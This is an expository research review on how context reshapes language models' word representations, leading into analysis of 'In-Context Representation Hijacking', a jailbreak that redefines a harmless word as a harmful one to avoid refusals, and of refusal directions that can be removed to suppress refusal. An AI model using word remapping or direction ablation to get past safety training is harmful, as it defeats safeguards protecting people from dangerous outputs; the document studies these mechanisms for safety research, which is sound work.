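A model can follow a label just by looking it up. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, asked whether context can change how a model represents a familiar word. They took common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", and placed each at random on a square grid. The prompt listed the words visited by a random walk, which starts at one word and repeatedly steps to a neighbouring one, with no mention of the grid. For a second layout, a ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead. The model, mainly a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, had to predict any neighbour of the last word.

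At each prompt length, the researchers averaged each word's hidden states at one layer over the last 50 tokens. They plotted these averages along the two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid or the ring.

Because such plots can mislead, they also computed the Dirichlet energy. For every pair of neighbours on the map, this takes the squared distance between the two words' average hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, and adds up the results:

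$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 .$$

Park and colleagues count each pair in both orders, which only doubles the total. The energy is low when neighbours on the map have similar hidden states.

Suppose the map is a line of three words, apple–car–bird, and each hidden state is a single number. At first apple is at 0, bird at 1 and car at 5, since apples and birds are both living things. Apple and car are 5 apart and car and bird are 4 apart, so the energy is $5^2 + 4^2 = 41$. If context moves car to 1 and bird to 2 while apple stays at 0, the energy drops to $1 + 1 = 2$.

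The energy would also drop if all three words moved closer together but kept the same order. Dividing by the total for all pairs, neighbours or not, corrects for this, because shrinking all distances equally doesn't change the resulting score. The first arrangement then scores 41/42, or 98%, and the second 2/6, or 33%.

In Llama, the energy fell as the context grew. The model's accuracy, the total probability it gave to valid neighbours, rose slowly at first and then steeply. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the steep rise, and larger grids needed more context before that rise began. Park and colleagues describe this as a sudden reorganisation, but the Bayesian account also predicts a slow start and then a steep rise as evidence steadily accumulates.

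The results also depended on the layer. On a ring that placed "apple" and "orange" far apart, the two words' averages were close together at layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but nearly opposite each other by layer 26 of 32.

Most of those words had no strong ties to one another. For a harder test, the researchers shuffled the days of the week, which language models already represent as a circle in calendar order, around a new ring. At layer 21, the old circle remained in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, which account for less of the variation, and the energy fell only in those two components.

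The model's predictions followed the calendar at first. That tendency dropped quickly and then faded, and with more examples the predictions followed the new ring, even though the calendar order still dominated the hidden states.

Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether the map affects predictions. They altered the last word's hidden state so that its position on the first two principal components matched another word's. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 61% of the time, against 20% without the change. On the grid, the figures were 57% and 17%. Adjusting the third component as well raised the rate to 77% on the ring and 68% on the grid.

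These components clearly affect the output. But they also help distinguish one word from another, so the change may have made the model mistake one word for the other without using a map.

### Copying as a simpler explanation

A model could solve the grid task by copying, without a map. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" the next time it reads "apple". This prediction will be valid because every step of a random walk joins two neighbours. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argued that Llama does this with two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each token into the next. Induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text.

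Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it because accuracy did not follow the curve of a perfect copier, which succeeds once a word has appeared once or twice. This comparison could not rule out copying, because a real copying circuit may be imperfect.

When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy on the grid fell from about 90% to 40%. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads instead reduced it to 30%, while switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85%.

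Turning off the previous-token heads removed the grid from the plot, but turning off the induction heads did not. Arditi concludes that the grid is probably a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it. The preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid, so, averaged over many visits, each word's hidden state becomes a blend of the word and its neighbours.

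In the three-word example, suppose we add to each word's starting number the average of its neighbours' numbers. Apple becomes $0 + 5 = 5$, bird becomes $1 + 5 = 6$, and car becomes $5 + 0.5 = 5.5$. The words are now in map order and the corrected energy is 33%, the same as in the ideal arrangement, even though we never worked out the map. Arditi applied the same operation to 16 random vectors and obtained a recognisable grid.

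Mixing does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the prompt, since previous-token heads work from the start. The model also seems to make some use of the grid. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication on a personal blog, jackransome removed from Llama's hidden states three directions that carried most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. With 32 copying heads switched off, removing the grid directions lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, close to the 19% expected by chance. Some of this loss may again come from the model confusing one word with another.

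A larger model did more than copy word for word. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B a grid in which every point had four related words, such as four animals or four foods. Each visit to a point showed one of its words at random. The researchers kept some pairs of words from neighbouring points out of the prompt. The model still favoured these unseen pairs over pairs from points that were not neighbours, though less strongly than it favoured pairs it had seen.

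A looser form of copying could produce the same result. If one animal has followed one food, a model might predict animals after other foods, much as the heads that Gao and Gao found match sentences by class. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on hidden states, so their experiment cannot distinguish this copying from a real map.

They did find a sign that models learn from context in more than one way. In the grid tasks, the path that hidden states took from word to word became straighter as the context grew, and straighter paths were associated with better predictions. In tasks that taught a rule through separate questions and answers, the hidden states of the answers showed no such trend, even when the model answered correctly.

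### Structure that models encode but cannot use

Continuing a random walk is an easy use of a map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested whether models could use the same structure in other ways. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if a researcher can read it from the hidden states but the model does not use it. They tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, all instruction-tuned. These models generally formed maps much as Llama had.

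The first experiment compared immediate with delayed use. In the immediate condition, the walk was in the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the delayed condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model gave the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. The models reliably chose a valid word in the immediate condition but struggled to do so after the short delay.

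The map was just as clear in the delayed condition, or slightly clearer, and a longer walk did not help. A possible reason, under the copying account, is that an induction head copies whatever followed the current token earlier, and after the delay the current token is a piece of formatting instead of a word on the map.

The second experiment added a rule that paired words by position, such as matching each word with the one two steps below it. After the walk, the prompt gave some example pairs, and the models had to name the partner of a new word. Their clearest success was on the 4-by-4 grid, where they reached about 40% accuracy for rules of one and two steps.

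That result is weak for the one-step rule, because naming a random neighbour would score 33%. On a line, where most words have only two neighbours, the same guess would score over 50%. The two-step rule has no such shortcut, so the 40% there is better evidence that models sometimes used the grid.

When the prompt listed every word's coordinates outright, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. Difficulty with the rule therefore cannot explain most of the failure.

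Lepori and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the same words in the walk and in the rule examples, and found that those in the examples reflected the grid less faithfully. A word that acquires a new role in one part of a prompt may therefore lose much of that role a little later, even though the model can still attend to the earlier text.

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, solved some of the rule problems on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were listed, both Gemini models scored almost perfectly. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often identified a grid of the right size.

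Limiting reasoning usually hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without it. All four models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so current systems may not show the same collapse on grids. The researchers could not examine the models' hidden states, so it is unclear whether the models failed to form a map or failed to use it.

### Outright redefinitions

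Defining a word changes its meaning more directly than a random walk does. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested redefinitions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, they instructed the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Averaged over all pairs, the redefinition raised the new word's probability from 0% to 59% and lowered the old word's from 18% to 2%.

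The researchers then put one more sentence between the instruction and the test. Its effect depended on how it used the two words, as these illustrations show:

| Sentence after the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|
| "Letter" where "mouse" belongs: "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| "Mouse" where "letter" belongs: "She mailed the mouse" | Preference switches back to "mouse" |
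| "Mouse" in its usual sense: "The mouse eats crumbs" | Preference switches back to "mouse" |
| "Letter" in its usual sense: "She mailed the letter" | "Letter" becomes less likely, but "mouse" hardly gains |

One ordinary sentence about a mouse could therefore undo an explicit instruction, even though the prompt never presented the sentence as a correction. Such sentences have little effect without the instruction, so the reversal is hard to explain with the simplest version of the Bayesian account, in which each sentence adds a fixed weight of evidence.

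Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge a weakness in the test, which tells the model how to read a word but measures which word it writes. The overall pattern stayed the same when they tried other wordings on 56 pairs, including one that told the model to change only how it interpreted the words and not how it produced them. The completions may therefore partly reflect a tendency to reuse words from the prompt, and not only a change in how the model interprets "letter".

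Even when a redefinition succeeds, the old meaning still has an effect. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the printed word names a different colour. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The right answer was "forest", but the old meaning pointed to "hospital". A control prompt gave the same definition to a word such as "class", which has no strong link to hospitals.

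Wang ran 176 such items on 11 open models, counting pretrained and instruction-tuned versions separately. In every model, the familiar word reduced the odds of the new answer against the old one, by an average factor of about 4 to 15. A model could still strongly prefer the new answer. In the "doctor" example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct favoured "forest" over "hospital" by a factor of about 3,000, compared with about 17 million in the control. A test that recorded only the model's preferred answer would have missed this reduction.

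The interference grew with the strength of the old association, except where the new meaning was the opposite of the old. It was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuning result seems to conflict with Jerry Wei and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning made it harder for Flan-PaLM to follow reversed labels. The results may differ because the prompts with reversed labels conveyed the new meaning only through examples, whereas Wang's stated it as a rule, and instruction tuning trains models to follow stated rules.

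Wang then looked for the hidden states behind the interference in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using words redefined as their opposites. Wang copied hidden states from the control prompt into the prompt with the familiar word. Copying them at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning in the definition, and the defined word in the question) restored 92% to 106% of the lost advantage on average. Copying them at only the best two positions, at the same layers, restored 59% to 89%.

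When the hidden state for the new meaning was copied from a different definition, the model on average favored the right answer less than with no copying. The definition's hidden states therefore have a causal effect on the answer. However, the substitute definitions usually contained a different word as the new meaning, so this test cannot distinguish the effect of linking a word to its definition from the effect of which word was supplied.

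### From a new meaning to a refusal

A plot or a probe can show that hidden states carry a new meaning, but only a change in behaviour, preferably after an intervention, can show that the model uses it. In the weekday test, for example, the new order was the weaker pattern in the hidden states but eventually governed the model's predictions. In the rule task, the hidden states contained a clear map, but it did little to help the model.

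One possible reason is that models handle new relations mainly by attending to the text that states them, rather than by rearranging hidden states into a map. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. In the paper's framework, gradual learning builds familiar relations into the layout of representations, so later inferences need little computation. Relations that are new in the context require selective attention and more computation at the time. The paper's interventions on neural networks supported this division.

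Whether a model uses a meaning also depends on the task. The same map helped models continue a walk but did not help them with a different task a few tokens later. Similarly, a model might use a remapped meaning to write its answer without that meaning affecting whether it refuses. Experiments with harmless words cannot detect this because they give the model nothing to refuse.

These experiments also do not show that a word takes on moral associations along with its new meaning. In the grid experiments, the new meaning is only a set of neighbours, so a model can learn that "apple" is next to "sand" without learning anything about what either word refers to. Redefining a word is closer to replacing a harmful term with a harmless one, because the model has to apply what it knows about something else to the substitute word. But the redefinition studies measured which of two words the model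 chose, which requires much less than recognising that a request is dangerous.

The harmless experiments suggest two ways refusal could fail. First, in an ordinary chat, the user's message introduces the new usage and the model would have to refuse in its reply. This matches the delayed condition in which Lepori and colleagues saw models struggle. Second, if the old meaning still affects answers after a definition, as in Wang's tests, an innocent old meaning might weaken any signal of harm from the new one. Both are conjectures until someone tests them on requests that a safety-trained model would normally refuse.

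Such a test also needs a harmless control. If a prompt redefines a word and the model cannot answer a harmless question that uses the new meaning, its failure to refuse a harmful question is weak evidence about its safety training.

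## Layer-by-layer readings of a redefined word in safety-trained models

*In-Context Representation Hijacking*, posted in December 2025 and published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, found that context can make a harmless word stand for a harmful one and so avoid refusal. To find out why, the paper traced the redefined word's hidden states through the layers of three safety-trained models. These readings help assess whether the new meaning forms too late to trigger a refusal.

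Reading a hidden state requires a tool that translates its numbers into words. All the available tools make errors, and some of these errors could make a word's meaning appear to change in a late layer when it did not.

### Turning hidden states into words

The simplest instrument is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to the hidden state $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

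$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

The logit lens is quick and needs no training, but it assumes that every layer stores information in the same format as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the format drifts from layer to layer, and that on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave no plausible predictions. The tuned lens corrects for this drift with a separately trained translation for each layer.

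Both lenses are also biased towards the next token, because $W_U$ is trained to predict it. The reading at "letter" in "the letter eats crumbs" may shift towards "eats", regardless of which meaning of "letter" the model represents.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to describe its own hidden states in words. The method runs the model on one text and copies the hidden state of one token. It then runs the model on a second text, written to draw out a description, and replaces a placeholder's hidden state with the copied one. The model's continuation of the second text is the reading. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna-13B described a country in the United Kingdom when the hidden state came from the first two layers, a royal title by layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6.

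The second text contains nothing from the first, so anything specific to the first text must have come through the copied hidden state. But the model keeps computing after the copy, and its remaining layers can add knowledge that was not in the hidden state. Patchscopes therefore shows what a model can compute from a hidden state, which may be more than it had computed by that layer. In a test, Patchscopes and both lenses predicted the model's output less well from the first ten layers than from later ones. In late layers, particular facts became harder to extract with Patchscopes, probably because the hidden states were shifting towards representing the next token.

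Anthropic researchers added another instrument in 2026. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, surfaces concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it is not about to say them. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to a token's hidden state would change the final hidden states of that token and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts:

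$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, and $t'$ runs over that position and all later ones. The matrix $J_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s format into the last layer's, and $W_U$ then maps the result to words. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the hidden state unchanged. Averaging over many texts separates the model's general readiness to output a word from how one particular text uses it.

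In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" over a range of layers and switched to the rest of "crookedly" only in the last few. The tuned lens tended to skip such intermediate content, which the model doesn't write, and give the output instead.

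The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It never captured more than 10% of the variance in a hidden state. It can also miss information that a model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next word of a passage set in the past, its prediction fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the model read the same passage to answer a question about when the events took place. The evidence for the lens comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, though in an invited commentary Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

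### The ordinary meaning first, the new one later

The study of remapped requests used the two older instruments, the logit lens and Patchscopes. The researchers applied the logit lens to one remapped request and a harmless counterpart in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and listed readings at every fifth or tenth layer. From layer 55 onwards, the top reading at the substitute word in the remapped request was the word it had replaced. That word never appeared in the readings for the harmless request.

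The replaced word appeared even earlier, at layer 40, on the article just before the remapped word. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* attributes this to the new meaning spreading slightly to a neighbouring token. A simpler explanation is that the logit lens picks up predictions, and after a passage about some subject, a model may expect the usual word for it to come next.

On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed no sign of the new meaning at any layer. The researchers therefore used Patchscopes for their main measurement, on 29 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They copied the remapped word's hidden state from each of the 32 layers into a second text where every item appears twice in a row, so the model should repeat whatever the hidden state represents. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the ordinary word and to the word it replaced.

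On average, the probability of the ordinary word was high in early layers and then declined, while that of the replaced word started low and rose in the middle to late layers. The ordinary meaning still dominated at layer 12, where the refusal direction controls refusal best in this model.

Some of this pattern could come from Patchscopes itself. According to the paper's appendix, its readings can be numerically unstable, and early layers mainly reflect the current token while late layers increasingly reflect the next one. The most faithful interpretation was often among the ten most likely words but not the top one. To compensate, the researchers added up the probabilities at two positions in the second text and compared them with a run in which they copied nothing. This removes some of the bias from the second text, but not the drift from current token to next token.

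An early reading of "letter" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the model still takes the word in its ordinary sense, or only that the hidden state still records which word is in the text. The model needs that record in any case, and a new meaning could be forming at the same time. The late rise of the new meaning is harder to explain as an artifact of the reading method, because the replacement had removed the original word from the prompt and the model could not have copied it from there.

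The researchers inserted each hidden state before the first layer of the second run, so a hidden state from layer 12 went through the whole model again. That extra computation should make a half-formed meaning easier to read, which strengthens the finding that the new meaning did not appear at layer 12. But the first layer normally receives plain token vectors, which early hidden states probably resemble more than late ones do. This would again favour the ordinary word in readings from early layers, which weakens the finding.

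### Too late or too weak

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* offers two explanations. The early-check explanation is that refusal depends mostly on early layers, and the word's meaning changes after those layers have checked it. The paper compares this to a known software flaw in which a program approves a file and someone alters the file before the program uses it.

The mixed-meaning explanation is that the hidden state holds both meanings at once, with the new meaning strong enough to shape the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal. Wang's experiments with harmless redefinitions make this plausible, since the old meaning of a word such as "doctor" still influenced the answer even when the model got it right.

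The average curve is gradual, which fits a mixed meaning, but 29 abrupt switches at 29 different layers would also average to a gradual curve. Separate readings for each request would distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers' evidence for a mixed meaning comes from the models' behaviour. They tested Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and varied the amount of context that supported the new meaning. The smallest models mostly answered about the ordinary word. Larger models needed less context to pick up the new meaning, and they refused more often as the context grew. The researchers interpret this as the new meaning gaining strength until it crosses the threshold for refusal.

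This trend fits the mixed-meaning explanation most directly, but it doesn't rule out an early check, because more context might also make the new meaning form in an earlier layer, in time for the check. Layer readings at several context lengths could distinguish the two explanations. If the crossover between the two meanings moves to earlier layers as context grows, timing remains a possible explanation. If the crossover stays in the same layer and the late readings get stronger, the new meaning was probably too weak.

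The trend may also have little to do with the remapped word. If a "letter" squeaks, fears cats and runs into a hole in the wall, readers can tell it is a mouse even if they ignore the word "letter". Similarly, a longer context about something harmful contains more ordinary words that point to harm, and a model could refuse because of those. Either way, the result counts against the simplest Bayesian prediction, that refusals fade as examples accumulate, and agrees with the version in which evidence for a harmful meaning is also evidence against complying.

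The study reported success rates of 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on o1. These rates are a poor guide to current assistants, because much stronger models have since replaced these commercial models from 2024, and the researchers told several developers about the weakness well before publication. The question of how the attack works does not depend on the rates.

### The missing comparison

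The researchers chose the 29 requests because remapping had stopped the model from refusing them. This is a reasonable way to study what happens when refusal fails, but it cannot show that the timing caused the failures, because the main measurement includes no remapped requests that the model refused.

Suppose the new meaning overtakes the old at layer 18 in remapped requests that the model answered. If this also happens at layer 18 in remapped requests that it refused, then the model can refuse even when the new meaning takes over late, and something else must explain the difference. If it happens at layer 10 in the refused requests, the early-check explanation has much stronger support. Refused cases are not hard to find in the Gemma results.

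Even a clear difference in timing would only be a correlation. Refused requests may be more blatant or use words with stronger associations, and either could make the new meaning form sooner without the timing affecting refusal. A model may also encode the new meaning without using it to decide whether to refuse, as in the grid experiments, where models encoded a map they could hardly use.

### Whether layer 12 is where the model decides

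The early-check explanation places the check at layer 12. That number comes from the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which compares hidden states for harmful and harmless requests and keeps the direction that works best for switching refusal on and off. The candidate directions come only from the formatting tokens that follow a request. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best direction came from layer 12, at the fifth token from the end of the prompt.

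The Patchscopes curve describes the remapped word, while the refusal layer describes a formatting token. At layer 12, attention gives the formatting token access to the remapped word only as it was when it entered that layer. If the word still has its ordinary meaning at that point, the formatting token cannot get the new meaning from it in layer 12, so this part of the early-check argument is sound.

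But the formatting token can also attend to every other token in the context. In the harmless example, it could draw on "squeaks" and "cats" without going through "letter". It also passes through 20 more layers, and nothing in the architecture stops one of them from using the finished meaning to push the hidden state towards refusal.

Later layers may also contribute to refusal, even though Arditi and colleagues chose layer 12. To suppress refusal, they remove the direction at every layer and every token. To induce it, they add the direction at every token, but only at the layer it came from. Layer 12 is thus where they found the most useful direction, and a good place to add it. Adding it there might work because layers 13 to 32 respond to it, in which case the decision to refuse comes after layer 12.

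The layer number also depends on how one selects the direction. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) compares selection rules, including one that uses only the model's hidden states and ignores its replies. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five combinations of selection rule and steering method resulted in layer 11, 12 or 15, and either the fifth-last or the last token. Layer 15 is much closer to the middle layers, where the meaning of the remapped word begins to change. Siu and colleagues excluded the later layers from the search, as they say earlier work did, so a late layer could not have been selected, whatever its role in refusal.

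Other evidence suggests that refusal does not depend on a single early check. Nguyen and colleagues found late-layer effects. In an older study, *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B, a 40-layer chat model that is now long out of date. They produced the first token of the reply from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers after it. When they used layers after the 13th, the model answered or began to answer 56% of a set of mostly harmful requests, compared with 39% normally. They concluded that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers and leaves harmful content readable in earlier ones, even when the final reply is safe.

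The 56% may overstate the effect, because it appears to pool several layers and count a request if any of them led to an answer, while the normal model had only one attempt. The scoring model also counted willingness alone as an answer, and human raters agreed only moderately about the same replies (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Skipping layers may also disrupt a reply for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Still, if an early check had determined by layer 13 whether the model would answer, skipping later layers should have made little difference.

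In Jacobian lens readings of Anthropic's models, training after the text-prediction stage caused safety concerns to appear while the model was still reading the user's message. Some assessment of harm therefore happens before the formatting tokens. Refusal may or may not depend on this early assessment, but a measurement that starts only after the request has ended would miss it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

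If refusals disappear because the new meaning comes too late, supplying it earlier should bring them back, whereas if the meaning is too weak, strengthening it should work even in late layers. Research on questions that take two steps to answer suggests a way to test this and shows what could go wrong.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. To recognise a harmful request that uses a redefined word, a model may similarly have to work out the word's new meaning before it can detect the harm. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes could first read the intermediate answer at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the whole question correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The gap was smaller or reversed in some other models.

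Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test whether lateness caused the failures. They recorded a token's hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again and put it into an earlier layer at the same position. This left the model more layers in which to use that state. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching corrected the answers to 32% to 66% of the failed questions.

Those figures count a question as corrected if any pair of source and destination layers worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that back-patching makes up for weak recall of a fact rather than late recall. This is the same dispute as the one over remapping. Back-patching alone can't settle it, because moving a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one usually makes the meaning both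 stronger and available sooner.

Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that meanings become readable in the order the model computes them. On questions that need four steps, Patchscopes could read Llama 3's final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but could read the first intermediate answer, at the token that names the subject, only from layer 5.6. This order would be impossible if each step had to wait for the one before. The reversal did not appear on two-step questions. Readings from very early layers are noisy, but the reversal remained after the researchers tried to filter out the noise.

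A better experiment would vary timing and strength separately. To vary timing, researchers can use back-patching to move the remapped word's hidden state to a layer before 12, while keeping the original balance between its ordinary and new meanings. To vary strength, they can leave the layers up to 12 unchanged and remove what remains of the ordinary meaning after layer 12.

The Jacobian lens can be used to adjust that balance. It assigns each word a direction at each layer, and a researcher can swap the strengths of two words while leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had thought of a sport, and swapping the soccer and rugby directions made it name rugby instead of soccer. Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the substitute into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Researchers could also hold a word's strength fixed in later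 layers to prevent the model from rebuilding a concept they had suppressed. These tools are less suited to the early layers, where the lens is noisy, and layer 12 of a 32-layer model is only just past the first third.

| Change to the remapped word's hidden states | If the meaning comes too late | If the meaning is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture of meanings, moved to before layer 12 | Refusals return | Little change |
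| Ordinary meaning removed, only after layer 12 | Little change | Refusals return |

The experiment needs remapped requests that the model answers and matched ones that it refuses. It also needs remapped harmless requests, because a model may refuse simply because a hidden state is unfamiliar. The main measure is the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. Suppose a change raises refusals of harmful requests from 20% to 60%, but also raises refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 45%. The harm gap is 15 percentage points before and after, so the change has made the model more likely to refuse in general but no better at recognising harm.

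The researchers should choose the layers on one set of requests and test them on another, because with hundreds of possible pairs, one could succeed by chance. They should also repeat the changes at earlier uses of the remapped word, because the formatting tokens can attend to those as well as to the one in the request.

If both changes restored refusals, lateness and weakness would each contribute to the failure. If neither did, the failure would probably occur after the word's meaning has formed, in the link between recognising harm and refusing.

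## Whether the model recognises harm and still fails to refuse

A model can answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, or despite recognising it. The reply may look the same in both cases, so researchers look in the model's hidden states for a signal of harmfulness and a signal of refusal, and check whether one can appear without the other.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

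Most of this work finds its signals by subtracting averages. Researchers run the model on a set $A$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the hidden state $h(x)$ for each request $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and compute

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

The result, $r$, is called the difference-of-means direction. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers instead of several thousand. Two harmful requests give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with an average of (5, 5). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 1). The difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the same direction with length 1 is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

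To read the signal in a hidden state $h$, researchers take the dot product $h \cdot \hat r$. This gives 7 for the harmful average and 2 for the harmless one. They can also change the hidden state while the model is running. Adding $r$ moves the harmless request at (1, 2) to (4, 6), where one of the harmful requests was. Removing the direction means subtracting whatever lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

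In the example, this moves both averages to the same point, (0.8, −0.6), so later layers can no longer use the difference between them.

Adding or removing a direction is stronger evidence than reading it. If the harmful requests in a set are longer than the harmless ones, or begin with "how" more often, a direction that separates the two sets well might track that difference instead of harm. Even a direction that does track harm may not affect the reply, like the word maps that Lepori and colleagues could read but models could hardly use. If adding the direction makes the model refuse, later layers must respond to it. But adding a large enough amount of almost any direction can disrupt a model, so a good experiment also tries random directions of the same size. An intervention shows what a direction does, which may not settle what it represents.

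Arditi and colleagues used this method to find the refusal direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction largely stopped these refusals and had little effect on knowledge and mathematics test scores. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For instance, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

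"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses the term "refusal direction" to describe the direction's function, and concedes that it might represent harm or danger instead. The paper's data could not settle this, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests therefore gives a direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal.

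A smaller experiment by Arditi and colleagues tentatively suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate. They took a meaningless string that an earlier method had optimised to prevent refusal and appended it to harmful requests in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The refusal signal at the last token fell to about the level seen with harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to that signal shifted their attention from the request to the string. Zou and colleagues, however, had earlier reported that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues noted this contrast but tested only one string on one model.

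### One refusal direction or several

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with a crime, declining a question too vague to answer and wrongly refusing a harmless request. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

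Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The researchers built a test set on which unaltered Gemma refused half the harmful requests and half the harmless ones. With any direction added, it refused at least 92% of both. The directions made the model refuse more but did not widen the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. They did change the wording of refusals, from warnings about illegality to statements that a language model has no body.

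Among requests the models had refused, removing the main safety direction turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87%. But Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while the models still refused about 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. That collapse is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure, because about half of the 11 kinds concern safety.

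Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added the direction for harmful content to Gemma-2-9B while it was refusing to reveal its own instructions. The model still refused, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave about 1 to 2. Separately, they switched off features aligned with harmful content, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Switching off features aligned with those questions did roughly the reverse. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts.

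According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. A single direction can still act as a strong switch for refusal, but it is probably a blend of several components, and some of them affect only how the refusal sounds. None of this work shows whether a model that complies has recognised the harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

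To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such cases, all in plain wording. They compared them with harmful requests that models refused and harmless requests that models answered. They made the comparison at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused much less often when the formatting tokens were missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

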